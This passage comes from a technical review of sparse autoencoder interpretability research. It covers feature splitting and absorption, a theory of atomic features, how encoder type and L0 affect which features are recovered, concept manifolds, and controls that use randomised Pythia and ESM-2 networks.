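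They first compared dictionaries of different sizes by moving latents between them, a method they call stitching. If adding a latent from a larger dictionary lowers the smaller one's reconstruction error, the latent carries information the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already represented that information and the added latent duplicates it. Testing every combination would take too long, so on GPT-2 they counted a latent as new if its cosine similarity to every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7.

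By this measure, 657 of the 1,536 latents in one GPT-2 dictionary (43%) had no counterpart in a dictionary half the size. One of them fires on "make sure". The smaller dictionary's error was 3.29 on text where that latent fires and 2.70 elsewhere, so it was missing something the latent captures. Much of what a larger dictionary adds is therefore new rather than split from existing latents. Of the remaining latents, some were narrower versions of a single latent in the smaller dictionary, while others resembled several at once, as a "blue square" latent would resemble "blue" and "square" latents. Bricken and colleagues had also noticed that latents merge as well as split when the dictionary grows.

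Leask and colleagues then trained a second sparse autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first. It described 49,152 GPT-2 latents with 2,304 "meta-latents", using about four for each latent. A latent for Albert Einstein was split into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The four wrong options were random latents, though, so knowing the general topic was often enough to pick the right one.

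These decompositions are also incomplete, since the meta-latents explain only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. The remaining 45% could be noise or, in Einstein's case, whatever is specific to him. A network might well store Einstein as a separate direction that partly overlaps with the directions for "scientist" and "German". The second autoencoder is also trained with a sparsity objective, so there is no more reason to treat its latents as basic than those of the first. The experiment does show that many latents in a large dictionary share parts, and that these parts resemble the latents of a small dictionary.

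### The theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that splitting is a stage that dictionaries pass through on the way to a stable set of features. Their theory starts from a strict version of the linear representation hypothesis. Every activation is a sum of a few "atoms",

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\, a_i,$$

where $M$ is the total number of atoms, at most $K$ of the strengths $z_i(x)$ are above zero on any input, and none are negative. The directions $a_i$ can overlap, but no combination of up to $2K$ of them may come close to cancelling out. Two different sparse descriptions therefore can't produce the same activation.

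From this they prove a uniqueness theorem. Suppose there are 10,000 atoms, with at most 20 active at a time. No dictionary of any size can reproduce every activation exactly with only 19 active latents. A dictionary with fewer than 10,000 latents would need at least 40 active latents on some inputs. Any exact dictionary with 10,000 latents and at most 20 active at a time must consist of the atoms themselves, perhaps in a different order.

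The theorem assumes that every combination of $K$ atoms occurs, at freely varying strengths. A hierarchy violates this assumption, since "short" never occurs without "starts with S". This is why the absorbing dictionary above could reconstruct everything with fewer active latents than the separate one.

Real dictionaries are also smaller than $M$ and reconstruct only approximately. The second theorem, which Peng and colleagues call the recovery principle, covers this case. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which atom $i$ is active, and number the atoms from the most common to the rarest. A dictionary of $m$ latents recovers every atom for which

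$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j > m} p_j.$$

The sum is the combined frequency of the atoms that don't fit in the dictionary, and $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on $m$ or $M$. A larger dictionary leaves out fewer atoms, so it recovers the common ones and adds rarer ones. Merging two common atoms into one direction doesn't help, because it causes errors whenever one occurs without the other.

The guarantee assumes that exactly $K$ atoms are active on every input, that the dictionary may use exactly $K$ latents per input, that for any two atoms, each regularly occurs without the other, and that training gets within a constant factor of the best possible error. The guarantee is also weak. If the frequency of the $j$-th atom falls as $1/j^2$, the number of atoms it covers grows only as the square root of the dictionary's size, so for 4,096 latents it is 64 times an unknown constant.

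A third theorem extends the principle to families in which a parent atom is active whenever one of its children is. A large enough dictionary will then contain a latent that fires with the parent and one that fires with each child. The worked example gave a different result because it made different assumptions. Its parent and child always had the same strength, whereas the theorem lets their strengths vary. "Short" might then have the activation $0.5p + c$, which the absorbing dictionary can't reproduce without subtracting $p$. The theorem also limits the number of active latents to $K$ instead of penalizing each one, so a dictionary gains nothing by using fewer. Whether large dictionaries stop absorbing therefore depends on how the strengths vary in real networks and on whether the researcher allows enough active latents.

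### Do latents survive in larger dictionaries and on other data?

The theory predicts that many latents in a small dictionary will reappear in all larger ones, that dictionaries trained on different data will share latents, and that large dictionaries will contain parents as well as children. Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which each turn a whole text into one vector. They trained TopK autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on about 90 million such vectors, and raised $k$ from 32 to 128 as the dictionaries grew.

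For the first prediction, a latent persists if every larger dictionary has a direction whose cosine similarity to it is at least 0.7. The table shows the percentage of latents that persist with the original $k$ and after retraining the smaller dictionary with $k = 128$.

| Latents | Gemini | Gemini, $k = 128$ | Nemotron | Nemotron, $k = 128$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59.2 | 43.2 | 50.6 | 41.0 |
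| 4,096 | 72.6 | 58.7 | 69.4 | 63.6 |
| 32,768 | 48.5 | 39.3 | 38.9 | 41.5 |

The headline figure of about 70% is for 4,096 latents, the best of these three sizes. It is still high, given that a second training run at that size reproduced only 87% of the Gemini latents. The number of persistent Gemini latents also grew with the dictionary, from 303 to 15,881, as the theory predicts. The theory doesn't predict any particular percentage, so a more specific test is whether common latents persist more often than rare ones. They did, and in dictionaries of 16,384 latents or more, frequency predicted persistence with an AUC between 0.80 and 0.92.

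Persistence doesn't rule out absorption, however. In Chanin and colleagues' synthetic test, the parent latent kept a perfect decoder direction while its encoder developed the gap, so comparing decoder directions would not have revealed the absorption. When Peng and colleagues compared how strongly latents fire on the same texts, rather than their directions, 59.7% of the Gemini latents and 66.4% of the Nemotron latents persisted. In their simulations, too, setting $k$ far too low worsened the match in firing more than the match in direction.

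To test the second prediction, they trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on five collections of text, some built from Wikipedia and some not. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched, depending on which two collections were compared, whereas for principal component analysis at most 15% matched, and typically about 1%. Some pairs shared training data because one collection includes the other four, but even the lowest figure, 26%, is far above chance in a space of 3,072 or more dimensions. The matching latents therefore don't depend on one particular dataset, though they could reflect properties that most text shares.

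### Parents that disappear and return

The third prediction bears most directly on splitting. Peng and colleagues used three hierarchies with known labels: the first one or two letters of a word, the country and continent of a city, and the biological classification of a species. For each label, they picked the best single latent on one half of the data and measured its F1 on the other half. Average F1 was highest with 65,536 or 131,072 latents at every level of each hierarchy, so general concepts did not give way to specific ones as the dictionaries grew.

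For some concepts, the parent disappeared at middle sizes and reappeared at larger ones. The table shows what percentage of words with each two-letter beginning activate the Gemini latent that best detects words starting with "a".

| Latents | $k$ | "ab" | "ah" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 96 | 100 | 88 | 99 |
| 2,048 | 32 | 24 | 100 | 34 | 39 |
| 131,072 | 128 | 95 | 100 | 93 | 98 |

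With 2,048 latents, other latents had taken over most words starting with "ab", "ap" and "as". These latents' directions were mixtures of the two-letter direction and the direction for "a", much like $(p + c)/\sqrt{2}$ in the worked example.

The paper explains the sequence with a family of three atoms, for pets, cats and dogs. With one latent, the best direction is a blend that fires on every pet. With two, the best directions are "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog", and no latent fires on all pets. With three, each atom can have its own latent, and the pet latent returns.

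This explanation attributes the loss of parent latents to a shortage of latents, but $k$ changed along with dictionary size, and the parents returned at 65,536 latents, where $k$ also last increased. When the researchers retrained smaller dictionaries with $k = 128$, the dip disappeared. The network and the data had not changed, and the smaller dictionaries had no more latents than before, so the limit on active latents, $k$, was the main cause. The data still matter, because absorption requires a hierarchy of concepts. But the disappearance of a parent latent from a dictionary is not evidence that the network lacks the general concept.

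The result may also explain why Leask and colleagues found composite latents. Their GPT-2 dictionaries grew from 768 to 98,304 latents, but the average number active rose only from 35 to 44. If large dictionaries need more active latents to keep general concepts separate from specific ones, we would expect composite latents in theirs.

It is unclear whether a higher $k$ would have the same effect inside a language model. Peng and colleagues studied only embedding models and left the residual stream to later work. In the residual stream of Gemma 2, wider dictionaries showed more absorption. This fits the theory if 65,000 latents is a middle size, but the theory doesn't specify how many latents would be enough, which makes it hard to refute.

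The geography test is also weaker than the other two. The researchers put each city in a question about its country or its continent, because no dictionary reliably detected the continent without one. They therefore never tested the parent and the child on the same activation, and the test can't show whether one absorbs the other.

### Evidence outside language

A vision study shows that one dictionary can contain latents at several levels of generality. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an autoencoder with 12,288 latents on each of DINOv2's 40 layers, using the token that summarises the whole image. The 1,000 classes of ImageNet belong to WordNet, a dictionary that arranges concepts in a tree. For each latent, the researchers found the smallest branch of the tree containing every class that activates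 it, then calculated coverage:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{classes that activate the latent}}{\text{all classes in that branch}}.$$

In layer 24, most latents fired either on one class or on many unrelated ones. The best exception fired on seven species of bird, a coverage of 0.119. In layer 36, 90 latents fired on every class of a branch with more than one class, including whales, warships, woodwind instruments, and sharks and rays. (The paper's discussion credits early layers with the stronger match, but its results show the opposite.)

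Ninety latents are less than 1% of the dictionary, and some of the branches are small. Olson and colleagues don't report how many matches would arise by chance. More importantly, they used only one dictionary size. Their results show that general latents exist in a vision model, but not whether those latents have gaps or would split in a larger dictionary.

The best evidence of composite latents outside language comes from Karvonen and colleagues' chess network, where many latents combined pieces that linear probes could detect separately. This work tests composition against known answers but doesn't track a latent from a smaller dictionary to a larger one.

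Simon and colleagues came closest to measuring feature splitting in protein models. They counted Swiss-Prot concepts in ESM3 and found more as the dictionary grew, but a rising total could hide the loss of some broad concepts. Kendiukhov, studying cell models, and Mishra, studying the forecasting model Chronos, used only one dictionary size per model, so their results can't show how features change with dictionary size.

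Tabular models and agents provide suggestive examples. In Elhadri and colleagues' classifier, three census latents differ mainly in their age limit. They look like splitting, or like a continuous quantity divided among several latents, but they don't show that a smaller dictionary would have had one latent in their place. The cause is clearer for the two Sokoban latents that share one channel. Latents can't be negative, so the autoencoder needs two of them to represent the two ends of one scale, whatever the data.

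### Dictionaries with a built-in hierarchy

If the objective causes absorption, a different objective might prevent it. One candidate is the Matryoshka design, which adds an extra reconstruction from only the first few latents. Suppose those include the parent latent, for "starts with S", but not the latent for "short". On "short", the squared error of the extra reconstruction is 2 if the parent is off and 1 if it fires at full strength. The extra loss is therefore lower when the parent fires, whereas the ordinary loss is lower when it stays off.

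*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) goes further and assigns latents to parents during training. A child latent can fire only if its parent does, which rules out the gap for every assigned pair. A separate reconstruction loss at each level encourages the parent and child to point towards the same concept. They report that the method matches or beats TopK and Matryoshka autoencoders on splitting and absorption in language models, and finds many more convincing parent–child pairs.

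They also show why such pairs need checking. Researchers usually call one latent the parent of another if it is active whenever the other is. By this definition, a latent that fires on words like "today" and "morning" counted as the parent of one that fires on "Republican" and "Democrat", because it was also weakly active on those words. A latent that fires on 20% of all tokens also counted as the parent of many unrelated latents. This is a reason for caution about the 114,762 parent–child pairs, such as "Potatoes" and "Hash browns", that Peng and colleagues extracted from their largest Gemini dictionary. They too identified pairs by joint activity, although they excluded very weak activations and required the parent to be at least five times as likely to fire when the child does. Their rule also accepts a parent that misses over a quarter of the child's cases, so the pairs may still include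 some absorption.

A tree gives each latent at most one parent, but "blue square" belongs under both "blue" and "square". In *When Trees Are Not Enough*, Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) allow several parents and add a step that reverses absorption. The step splits a child's direction into the parts that point along its parents and a remainder, then transfers those parts to the parent latents. For example, a latent with direction $(p + c)/\sqrt{2}$ and activation 1.41 becomes $p$ and $c$, each with activation 1. The reconstruction stays the same but now takes two active latents, so ordinary training doesn't make this change by itself. Shen and colleagues report that the step substantially reduces absorption.

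A hierarchy that the autoencoder's design imposes is weaker evidence about the network than one that appears without it. Peng and colleagues think ordinary autoencoders would need such designs less if they had enough latents and enough of them were active. Outside language, the results for Matryoshka dictionaries are mixed. They did well in Beattie and colleagues' comparison on DINOv3, though TopK may account for part of the gain. On the smallest ESM-2 model, a Matryoshka dictionary matched fewer Swiss-Prot concepts than a plain TopK one.

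## Which structures can each type of sparse autoencoder recover?

Raising the number of active latents was enough to bring back general latents that had seemed lost. The choice of encoder can matter just as much, because each type can detect only concepts that the network arranges in certain ways.

### Encoders as projections

Hindupur and colleagues describe the nonlinear step of an encoder as a projection, which replaces a vector $v$ with the nearest point in some set $S$:

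$$\Pi_S(v) = \arg\min_{\pi \in S} \|\pi - v\|_2^2.$$

Suppose the encoder's linear step gives $v = (3, -1, 2)$. For ReLU, $S$ contains every vector without negative entries, and the one nearest to $v$ is $(3, 0, 2)$. For TopK with $k = 1$, the vectors in $S$ must also have at most one positive entry, so the nearest is $(3, 0, 0)$. JumpReLU combines a ReLU with a projection onto vectors of zeros and ones, which switches each latent on or off. With a threshold of 2.5, it also gives $(3, 0, 0)$.

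The set determines the region of activation space where a latent fires. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent fires when its value passes a fixed threshold, regardless of the other latents, so its region is one side of a flat boundary. A TopK latent fires only when its value is among the k largest. If the encoder has no offsets, scaling an activation up or down scales every latent's value by the same factor and leaves their ranking unchanged. The region therefore depends only on the activation's direction and consists of one or more cones with their tips at the origin.

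| Encoder | A latent fires on | Concepts it suits | Concepts it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | One side of a flat boundary | Those a flat boundary can separate, of any dimension | Those surrounded by other concepts |
| TopK | A cone of directions | Those that differ in angle and need equally many latents | Those that need more than $k$ latents |

No single latent of any of these types can isolate a middle range of magnitudes along one direction. A latent with a flat boundary that fires on medium activations also fires on all the stronger ones or all the weaker ones, and a latent that fires within a cone does so at every magnitude. This limit could matter in practice, because there is evidence, cited by Hindupur and colleagues, that some recurrent networks encode information in magnitude as well as in direction.

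### Clusters that test these assumptions

To test the flat-boundary limit, Hindupur and colleagues placed six clusters of points in a plane, each representing a concept. The clusters were 60 degrees apart and alternately at distances of 1 and 3 from the centre. A straight line can separate any outer cluster from the rest, but each inner cluster lies inside the triangle formed by the three outer ones, so no line can separate it from all three.

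ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached an F1 of 1 for an outer cluster but never more than 0.5 for an inner one. A latent that fired on an inner cluster and both its neighbours would score 0.5. The clusters all differ in angle, so the theory predicts that TopK should handle them well, but it scored only moderately on both outer and inner clusters. The experiment therefore supports the theory's prediction for ReLU and JumpReLU better than its prediction for TopK.

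A second experiment used five clusters in 128 dimensions, which had the same total variance but filled subspaces of 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK brought a cluster's reconstruction error below 20% of its variance only when $k$ exceeded the cluster's dimension. With $k = 8$, it could reconstruct the six-dimensional cluster but none of the others. ReLU and JumpReLU used more latents for the higher-dimensional clusters. BatchTopK, which Hindupur and colleagues did not test, can also vary the number of latents from input to input, so it might avoid this problem.

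The same difficulties appeared in a two-layer transformer trained on sentences from an artificial grammar. Different parts of speech needed different values of $k$, and the ReLU and JumpReLU latents detected some of them poorly. Hindupur and colleagues also designed an autoencoder, SpaDE, whose latents respond to an activation's distance from learned points. It had the highest F1 scores for parts of speech and for ten image classes in DINOv2.

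SpaDE's designers built it for the two properties they were testing, so its success is expected. It also split one synthetic cluster into two. More importantly, all these tests used mutually exclusive concepts, such as noun and verb. Under superposition, an activation is a sum of several concepts present together, and a threshold along a direction is a sensible way to detect one of them. The flat-boundary limit therefore matters more if real networks often separate concepts into clusters than if they usually add them together.

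### Recovering 3,200 known directions

Korznikov and colleagues tested the additive case, which should suit sparse autoencoders best. In their synthetic test, each activation is a sum of about 20 of 3,200 known directions, and the autoencoders had the right number of latents and target L0.

In one version, every direction was equally common, and TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders recovered almost none. For BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 directions had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. These three types still explained about 67% of the variance, so the failure was hard to detect from their reconstruction scores. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK did better because its strict limit on active latents for every input allows fewer alternative solutions.

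In the more realistic version, the most common direction was present in about 6% of inputs and the rarest in about one input in 316,000. All four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. (The uniqueness theorem of Peng and colleagues doesn't apply here, because it assumes exact reconstruction.)

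Korznikov and colleagues' test is unusually hard because its features overlap so much. It uses 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, and a typical direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.36 with its nearest neighbour. In *SynthSAEBench*, which has 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, the figure is about 0.15. *SynthSAEBench* estimates that a billion features would overlap to a similar degree in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B. If that is right, overlap is a bigger problem in the test than in real networks. But the test also leaves out correlations between features, which make recovery harder.

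*SynthSAEBench* includes such correlations and arranges 10,880 of its features in hierarchies. None of the five types it tested recovered the features perfectly. Matryoshka autoencoders had the best latents despite poor reconstruction. Matching pursuit, which chooses latents one at a time to fit the remaining error, reconstructed well but had poor latents. It improved reconstruction by using accidental overlaps between features, without learning the features themselves. This somewhat supports Bricken and colleagues' preference for a simple encoder over a stronger algorithm.

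However, the ranking of types is not settled. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their own four autoencoders on the *SynthSAEBench* data, TopK did best and Matryoshka worst. The two studies used different settings and measured recovery differently, and *SynthSAEBench* did not test plain TopK. TopK's advantage also does not clearly carry over to language models, where TopK dictionaries with frozen random parts score almost as well as trained ones.

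### Why common features win

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as a decision about where to spend latents. Suppose feature $i$ is present in a share $p_i$ of inputs, always at strength 1. Without a latent, it adds an error of 1 whenever it appears. With one, it adds only the sparsity penalty $\lambda$. A latent for feature $i$ therefore reduces the average loss by

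$$p_i(1 - \lambda),$$

and a dictionary with $N$ latents does best by covering the $N$ most common features.

A shortage of latents can't be the whole reason for the result above, because there was one latent for every direction. The most common 8% of directions account for about 55% of all appearances, and the most common 43% for nearly 99%. The rarest 57% therefore contribute only about 1% of the variance, while the autoencoders left 29% unexplained. Most of that error must involve common directions, so using spare latents on them probably reduced the error more than learning the rare ones would have. There are also very few examples of the rarest directions to learn from.

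We should therefore expect any dictionary to represent common properties better than rare ones. If a dictionary has no latent for a rare property, such as an unusual enzyme mechanism or type of robot failure, a sensible check would be to train it on data with more examples of that property.

### The scale of the input coordinates

Training with squared error also assumes that an error of a given size matters equally in every direction. In *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, Xiao and Wilson (2026) studied what happens when a network's output layer stretches some directions far more than others. They generated data by adding two of 16 known directions in eight dimensions, with some coordinates stretched up to 100 times as much as others. The stretching is reversible, so it neither adds nor removes information.

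Undoing the stretching raised the average cosine similarity between learned and true directions from 0.50 to 0.84 when the directions had been added together before the stretching, but lowered it from 0.84 to 0.48 when they had been added together in the final coordinates. Recovery was always best in the coordinates where the data were sparse sums. Whitening probably carries a similar risk, although it rescales activations by their variance rather than by the output layer's weights. It may reveal features in one network and distort them in another, even with the same type of autoencoder.

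### Angles, positions and other continuous quantities

So far, each feature has been a single direction. But some quantities vary continuously, such as the orientation of an edge in an image, the phase of a daily cycle in electricity demand, or the position of a robot's joint. A network may store such a quantity along a curve or a curved surface, which researchers call a manifold.

Points on a circle of radius 1 need two dimensions. Four latents pointing right, left, up and down can reconstruct every point exactly, with no more than two active at a time. The sum of their values is $|\cos\theta| + |\sin\theta|$, which averages 1.27. With eight evenly spaced latents and ideal values, the average sum falls to 1.05, and with 24 to 1.01. An L1 penalty therefore favours more latents that each cover a smaller arc, although the gain soon becomes small. Michaud and colleagues call this tiling and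 observed it when they trained ReLU autoencoders with 4, 8 and 24 latents on a circle.

Tiling looks just like feature splitting. A latent that covers a quarter of the circle in a small dictionary is replaced by several narrower ones in a larger dictionary, even though the circle represents a single quantity. Neighbouring latents also become nearly parallel, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 when there are 24 latents.

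It could also use up latents that rarer features need. Michaud and colleagues assume that the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature falls as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and that the loss on a manifold falls as $n^{-\beta}$ when $n$ latents tile it. If $\beta < \alpha$, the number of features with at least one latent grows only as

$$D(N) \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)},$$

which is slower than the dictionary size $N$. In one simulation, only the most common feature was a manifold, and $\beta$ was far below $\alpha$. A dictionary of 100 million latents found just 3 million features and spent the other 97 million latents on the manifold.

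Nobody knows $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for real networks, but Michaud and colleagues found a reason for optimism. When the points varied in distance from the centre as well as in angle, the loss stopped improving after a few latents, and the autoencoders did not tile. This is probably because ReLU latents have flat boundaries. On a circle of fixed radius, a straight line cuts off an arc. If the radius varies, the same line misses points near the centre at the right angle and includes points farther out at neighbouring angles. TopK latents select by angle, so they might continue to tile, but this experiment used only ReLU.

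Real language models contain such curves. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) used principal component analysis instead of an autoencoder and found them for days, colours, ages and temperatures in Llama-3.1-8B. When they moved an activation gradually from "Wednesday" to "Thursday", the model's output probabilities changed smoothly. The curve is therefore a property of the network and affects its output.

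They distinguish three ways a dictionary can represent a manifold. In capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the whole manifold, and their values vary with position on it. In shattering, separate latents cover separate pieces. In dilution, a mixture of the two, many redundant latents cover overlapping pieces. On synthetic circles, spheres and other shapes, dictionaries captured manifolds best with an intermediate number of active latents.

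They trained five types of autoencoder on Llama and kept only those that explained over 85% of the variance. On average, these showed dilution, needing many more latents per manifold than the manifold had dimensions. For calendar years, some latents fired on years with the same final digit, while others carried information about the decade. For days of the week, TopK divided the space into regions by angle and the L1 autoencoder divided it with flat boundaries, as Hindupur and colleagues' theory predicts. Because the network and the concept were the same, the differences in the regions' shapes came from the autoencoders.

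Each latent can seem perfectly monosemantic even when it captures only one piece of a larger structure. A judge could accurately predict a latent's activations from a description such as "Tuesday" or "the 1980s", but the score would not show that the latent belongs to a larger structure. Bhalla and colleagues could recover some groups by looking at which latents fire together or exclude one another, while the similarity of decoder directions failed to identify them. They consider this grouping method a workaround, because latents with overlapping ranges blur the pattern.

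This problem is probably more serious for images, time series and control than for text, because many of the relevant quantities in those domains are continuous. Olshausen and Field's 1996 edge detectors divided angle and position among many units. In time series, a latent that covers the middle of a range is hard to name by correlation. If it fires on moderate slopes but not on steep rises or falls, its correlation with slope may be close to zero. This could be one reason Mishra could name so few of the latents in Chronos.

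If a control model represents a joint's angle on a circle, turning the joint further requires lowering the latent for its present angle while raising the neighbouring latent. Raising only the latent for the present angle lengthens the activation and pushes it off the circle. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this is why steering with single latents is often unreliable, though they did not test the explanation on robots.

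A single latent can represent some continuous quantities. For example, if a network represents brightness as distance from zero along a straight line, one latent can represent it by how strongly it fires, and additional latents in the same direction would not reduce the loss.

### Too few or too many active latents

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that setting L0 to the wrong value produces wrong features, though researchers usually treat L0 as a trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction and accept any reasonably low value.

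Suppose two perpendicular features, $a$ and $b$, each have a correct latent, but only one latent can be active at a time. When both features are present at strength 1, the autoencoder has to leave one out, which gives a squared error of 1. Tilting the latent for $b$ by a small angle $\varphi$ towards $a$ reduces this error by about $2\varphi$ and raises the error on inputs with $b$ alone by only about $\varphi^2$. If the features ever occur together, a small enough tilt therefore lowers the loss, so training moves away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there.

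Chanin and Garriga-Alonso observed this with five synthetic features, with an average of two active at a time. At an L0 of 2, the autoencoder learned all five. At an L0 of 1.8, training moved it away from the correct solution it had started from. Four of its latents took on some of the fifth feature's direction if they were positively correlated with that feature, and some of the opposite direction if they were negatively correlated with it.

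In a larger test, with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, an autoencoder with an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73. The correct dictionary had an error of 4.88 at the same L0, so choosing between them by reconstruction error would mean rejecting the correct one. A low L0 damaged every latent. An L0 of 18 also produced mixtures but left many latents correct. Lowering L0 from 20 to 11 during training still led to the right features, but raising it from 2 to 11 did not fully repair the damage.

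In real networks, the right L0 is unknown. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest using the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder directions as a guide, because latents that mix in the same features point in more similar directions. In the synthetic tests, this average was lowest at the true L0. For BatchTopK dictionaries of 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers that used a few latents were also most accurate at an L0 of about 200. Many public dictionaries for language models have an L0 below 100.

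This does not establish that 200 is the correct L0. For one Gemma layer, the curve was almost flat over a wide range, so the measure is better at ruling out low values than at finding the best one. At an L0 of 750, some Gemma latents seemed to have become cleaner and others more mixed, which suggests that no single value suits all of them. A correct L0 also isn't sufficient, since three of Korznikov and colleagues' four types of sparse autoencoder failed even with exactly the right target L0.

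The measure needs no labels, so researchers could use it in biology, where good labels are often missing. It would also be useful for clinical records. Sainsbury and colleagues' latents in later layers each responded to many types of event, possibly because L0 was too low. Training the same dictionary with 64 or 128 active latents instead of 16 would help test this.

### Patterns to expect in any domain

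Several findings could recur across language models, protein models and robot policies even if the models have no deep similarity. If some properties are much more common than others, the training objective alone favours latents for the common ones. If the activations contain a curve, larger dictionaries will tend to cut it into narrower pieces, which will look like feature splitting whether the curve represents dates, edge angles or joint positions. If L0 is too low, latents will blend correlated properties. Explained variance can be high despite all of these problems, so a high value doesn't show that a dictionary has found the right features.

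These biases don't determine which concepts the latents match. A sparsity penalty contains no information about zinc-binding sites or chess pieces, so a dictionary can match them only if the activations carry that information, whether it comes from training or from the input. The biases alone also wouldn't explain why dictionaries of the same size matched far more Swiss-Prot concepts in the larger ESM-2 model than in the smaller one.

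Differences between networks can still mislead, because a bias's effect depends on how each network arranges its activations. For example, two image models might encode the same ten classes, but the first stores them where flat boundaries can separate them, while the second stores some classes inside a ring of others. A ReLU dictionary would find more classes in the first model. Training a nonlinear classifier on the raw activations would show whether the missing classes are absent from the network or only from the dictionary.

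## Do the results survive when the network or the dictionary is random?

If a sparse autoencoder's biases were enough to produce interpretable latents, it would produce them even where there was nothing to find. Randomising the network tests whether a result depends on what the network learned, and randomising part of the dictionary tests whether it depends on fitting the dictionary. The two controls can give different results. For example, if almost any direction in a trained network responded to something describable, interpretable latents would require a trained network but not a fitted dictionary.

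### Random versions of Pythia

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK autoencoders on the residual stream, with 32 latents active at a time, and compared each trained model with three random versions:

- a version with every weight replaced by a random number, drawn so that each weight matrix kept its mean and variance;
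- a version that kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that stand for tokens) and randomised everything else;
- the model as it was before training began.

They also ran the trained model on noise, by giving every token a new random embedding each time it occurred.

For each autoencoder, they sampled 100 latents and scored machine-written descriptions by fuzzing, the test with marked words. In Pythia-6.9B, the trained and random versions had overlapping scores, while the model running on noise scored close to chance. Reconstruction quality was also broadly similar for trained and random models. In Pythia-70M, the random versions scored lower than the trained one. Bricken and colleagues also found clearly lower scores when they shuffled the weights of a one-layer transformer.

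The near-chance score on noise shows little more than that the judge doesn't give high scores to everything. If every token gets fresh noise, the activations have nothing to do with the text, so no description of the text could predict them.

How researchers randomise the weights also matters. The version from before training resembled the trained model less than the other two randomised versions did, especially in the total of the latent values. Heap and colleagues suspect this is because training changes the size of the weights, and the other two versions keep the trained size.

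The study used 100 latents per autoencoder and one family of models, so it could have missed small differences between trained and random networks. Its main conclusion, that a high average score is not evidence that an autoencoder has found learned features, depends only on the large similarity between them. Heap and colleagues don't claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones.

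### Token entropy

The latents themselves did differ. To measure how, Heap and colleagues took the passages that activate a latent most and calculated the share $p_t$ of its total activation that falls on each token $t$. The entropy of these shares is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \ln p_t.$$

A latent that fires only on "the" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on four tokens has an entropy of $\ln 4$, or 1.39. Entropy rose with depth in trained models. In random models it was generally lower and did not rise, so their latents mostly responded to one token or a few.

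That explains the high scores, because fuzzing scores an accurate description of a single-token latent, such as "fires on the word 'the'", as highly as an accurate description of an abstract one. Even a random embedding gives each token a fixed vector, and the residual stream carries that vector through the later layers, so an autoencoder can assign latents to individual tokens even when the language model is untrained. This may also be why the gap between trained and random models was larger in Pythia-70M. At 64 latents per dimension, its dictionaries had about 33,000 latents for a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, too few to give each token its own, while those for Pythia-6.9B had about 262,000.

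Heap and colleagues present entropy as a rough indicator of abstractness, but it can mislead in both directions. Latents from the model running on noise had consistently high entropy, although they represented nothing in the text. A latent that fired on "bank" only when it meant the side of a river would have an entropy of 0, even though it depended on context. High entropy is therefore a good sign only if the latent's description also predicts its activations well.

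### Is the sparsity preserved or created?

Heap and colleagues give two possible reasons why random networks look so much like trained ones. The input may already be a sum of a few sparse features, which a random network passes along, or the random network may make activations sparser.

For a single layer without a nonlinear step, preservation is simple algebra. Suppose the input is $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where $z$ is a sparse list of feature strengths, the columns of $D$ are the feature directions and $\varepsilon$ is a little noise. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

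$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon.$$

The strengths $z$ are unchanged and only the directions are new, so an autoencoder could find the same features in the output.

To test the second explanation, they passed artificial data built from sparse features, and Gaussian noise with the same mean and standard deviation, through a small random network with a nonlinear step. Autoencoders needed much less activity to reconstruct the sparse data than the noise before the network, but only slightly less after it, because the network's output was fairly sparse in both cases. Passing ready-made word vectors through a random network also made them easier to reconstruct sparsely. The network therefore seems to create some sparsity itself.

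Heap and colleagues leave open which explanation matters more in Pythia. Sparsity created by random layers could explain good reconstruction, but it wouldn't by itself explain high description scores, because a description succeeds only if the latent follows something in the text. The high scores are probably due mainly to preserved information about the input, especially which token is present.

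### Random networks in other domains

Studies of non-language models have mostly compared latents with external labels, and random networks usually match those labels much less well than trained ones. In Simon and Zou's shuffled copy of ESM-2, no latents matched Swiss-Prot concepts, but hundreds were each strongly associated with a single amino acid, which is a token in this model. A study that counted any describable latent as a success would have found many in the shuffled network. Simon and Zou tried 6 training settings per layer for the shuffled network and 20 for the real one, but that can't explain finding 143 concepts in the real network and none in the shuffled one.

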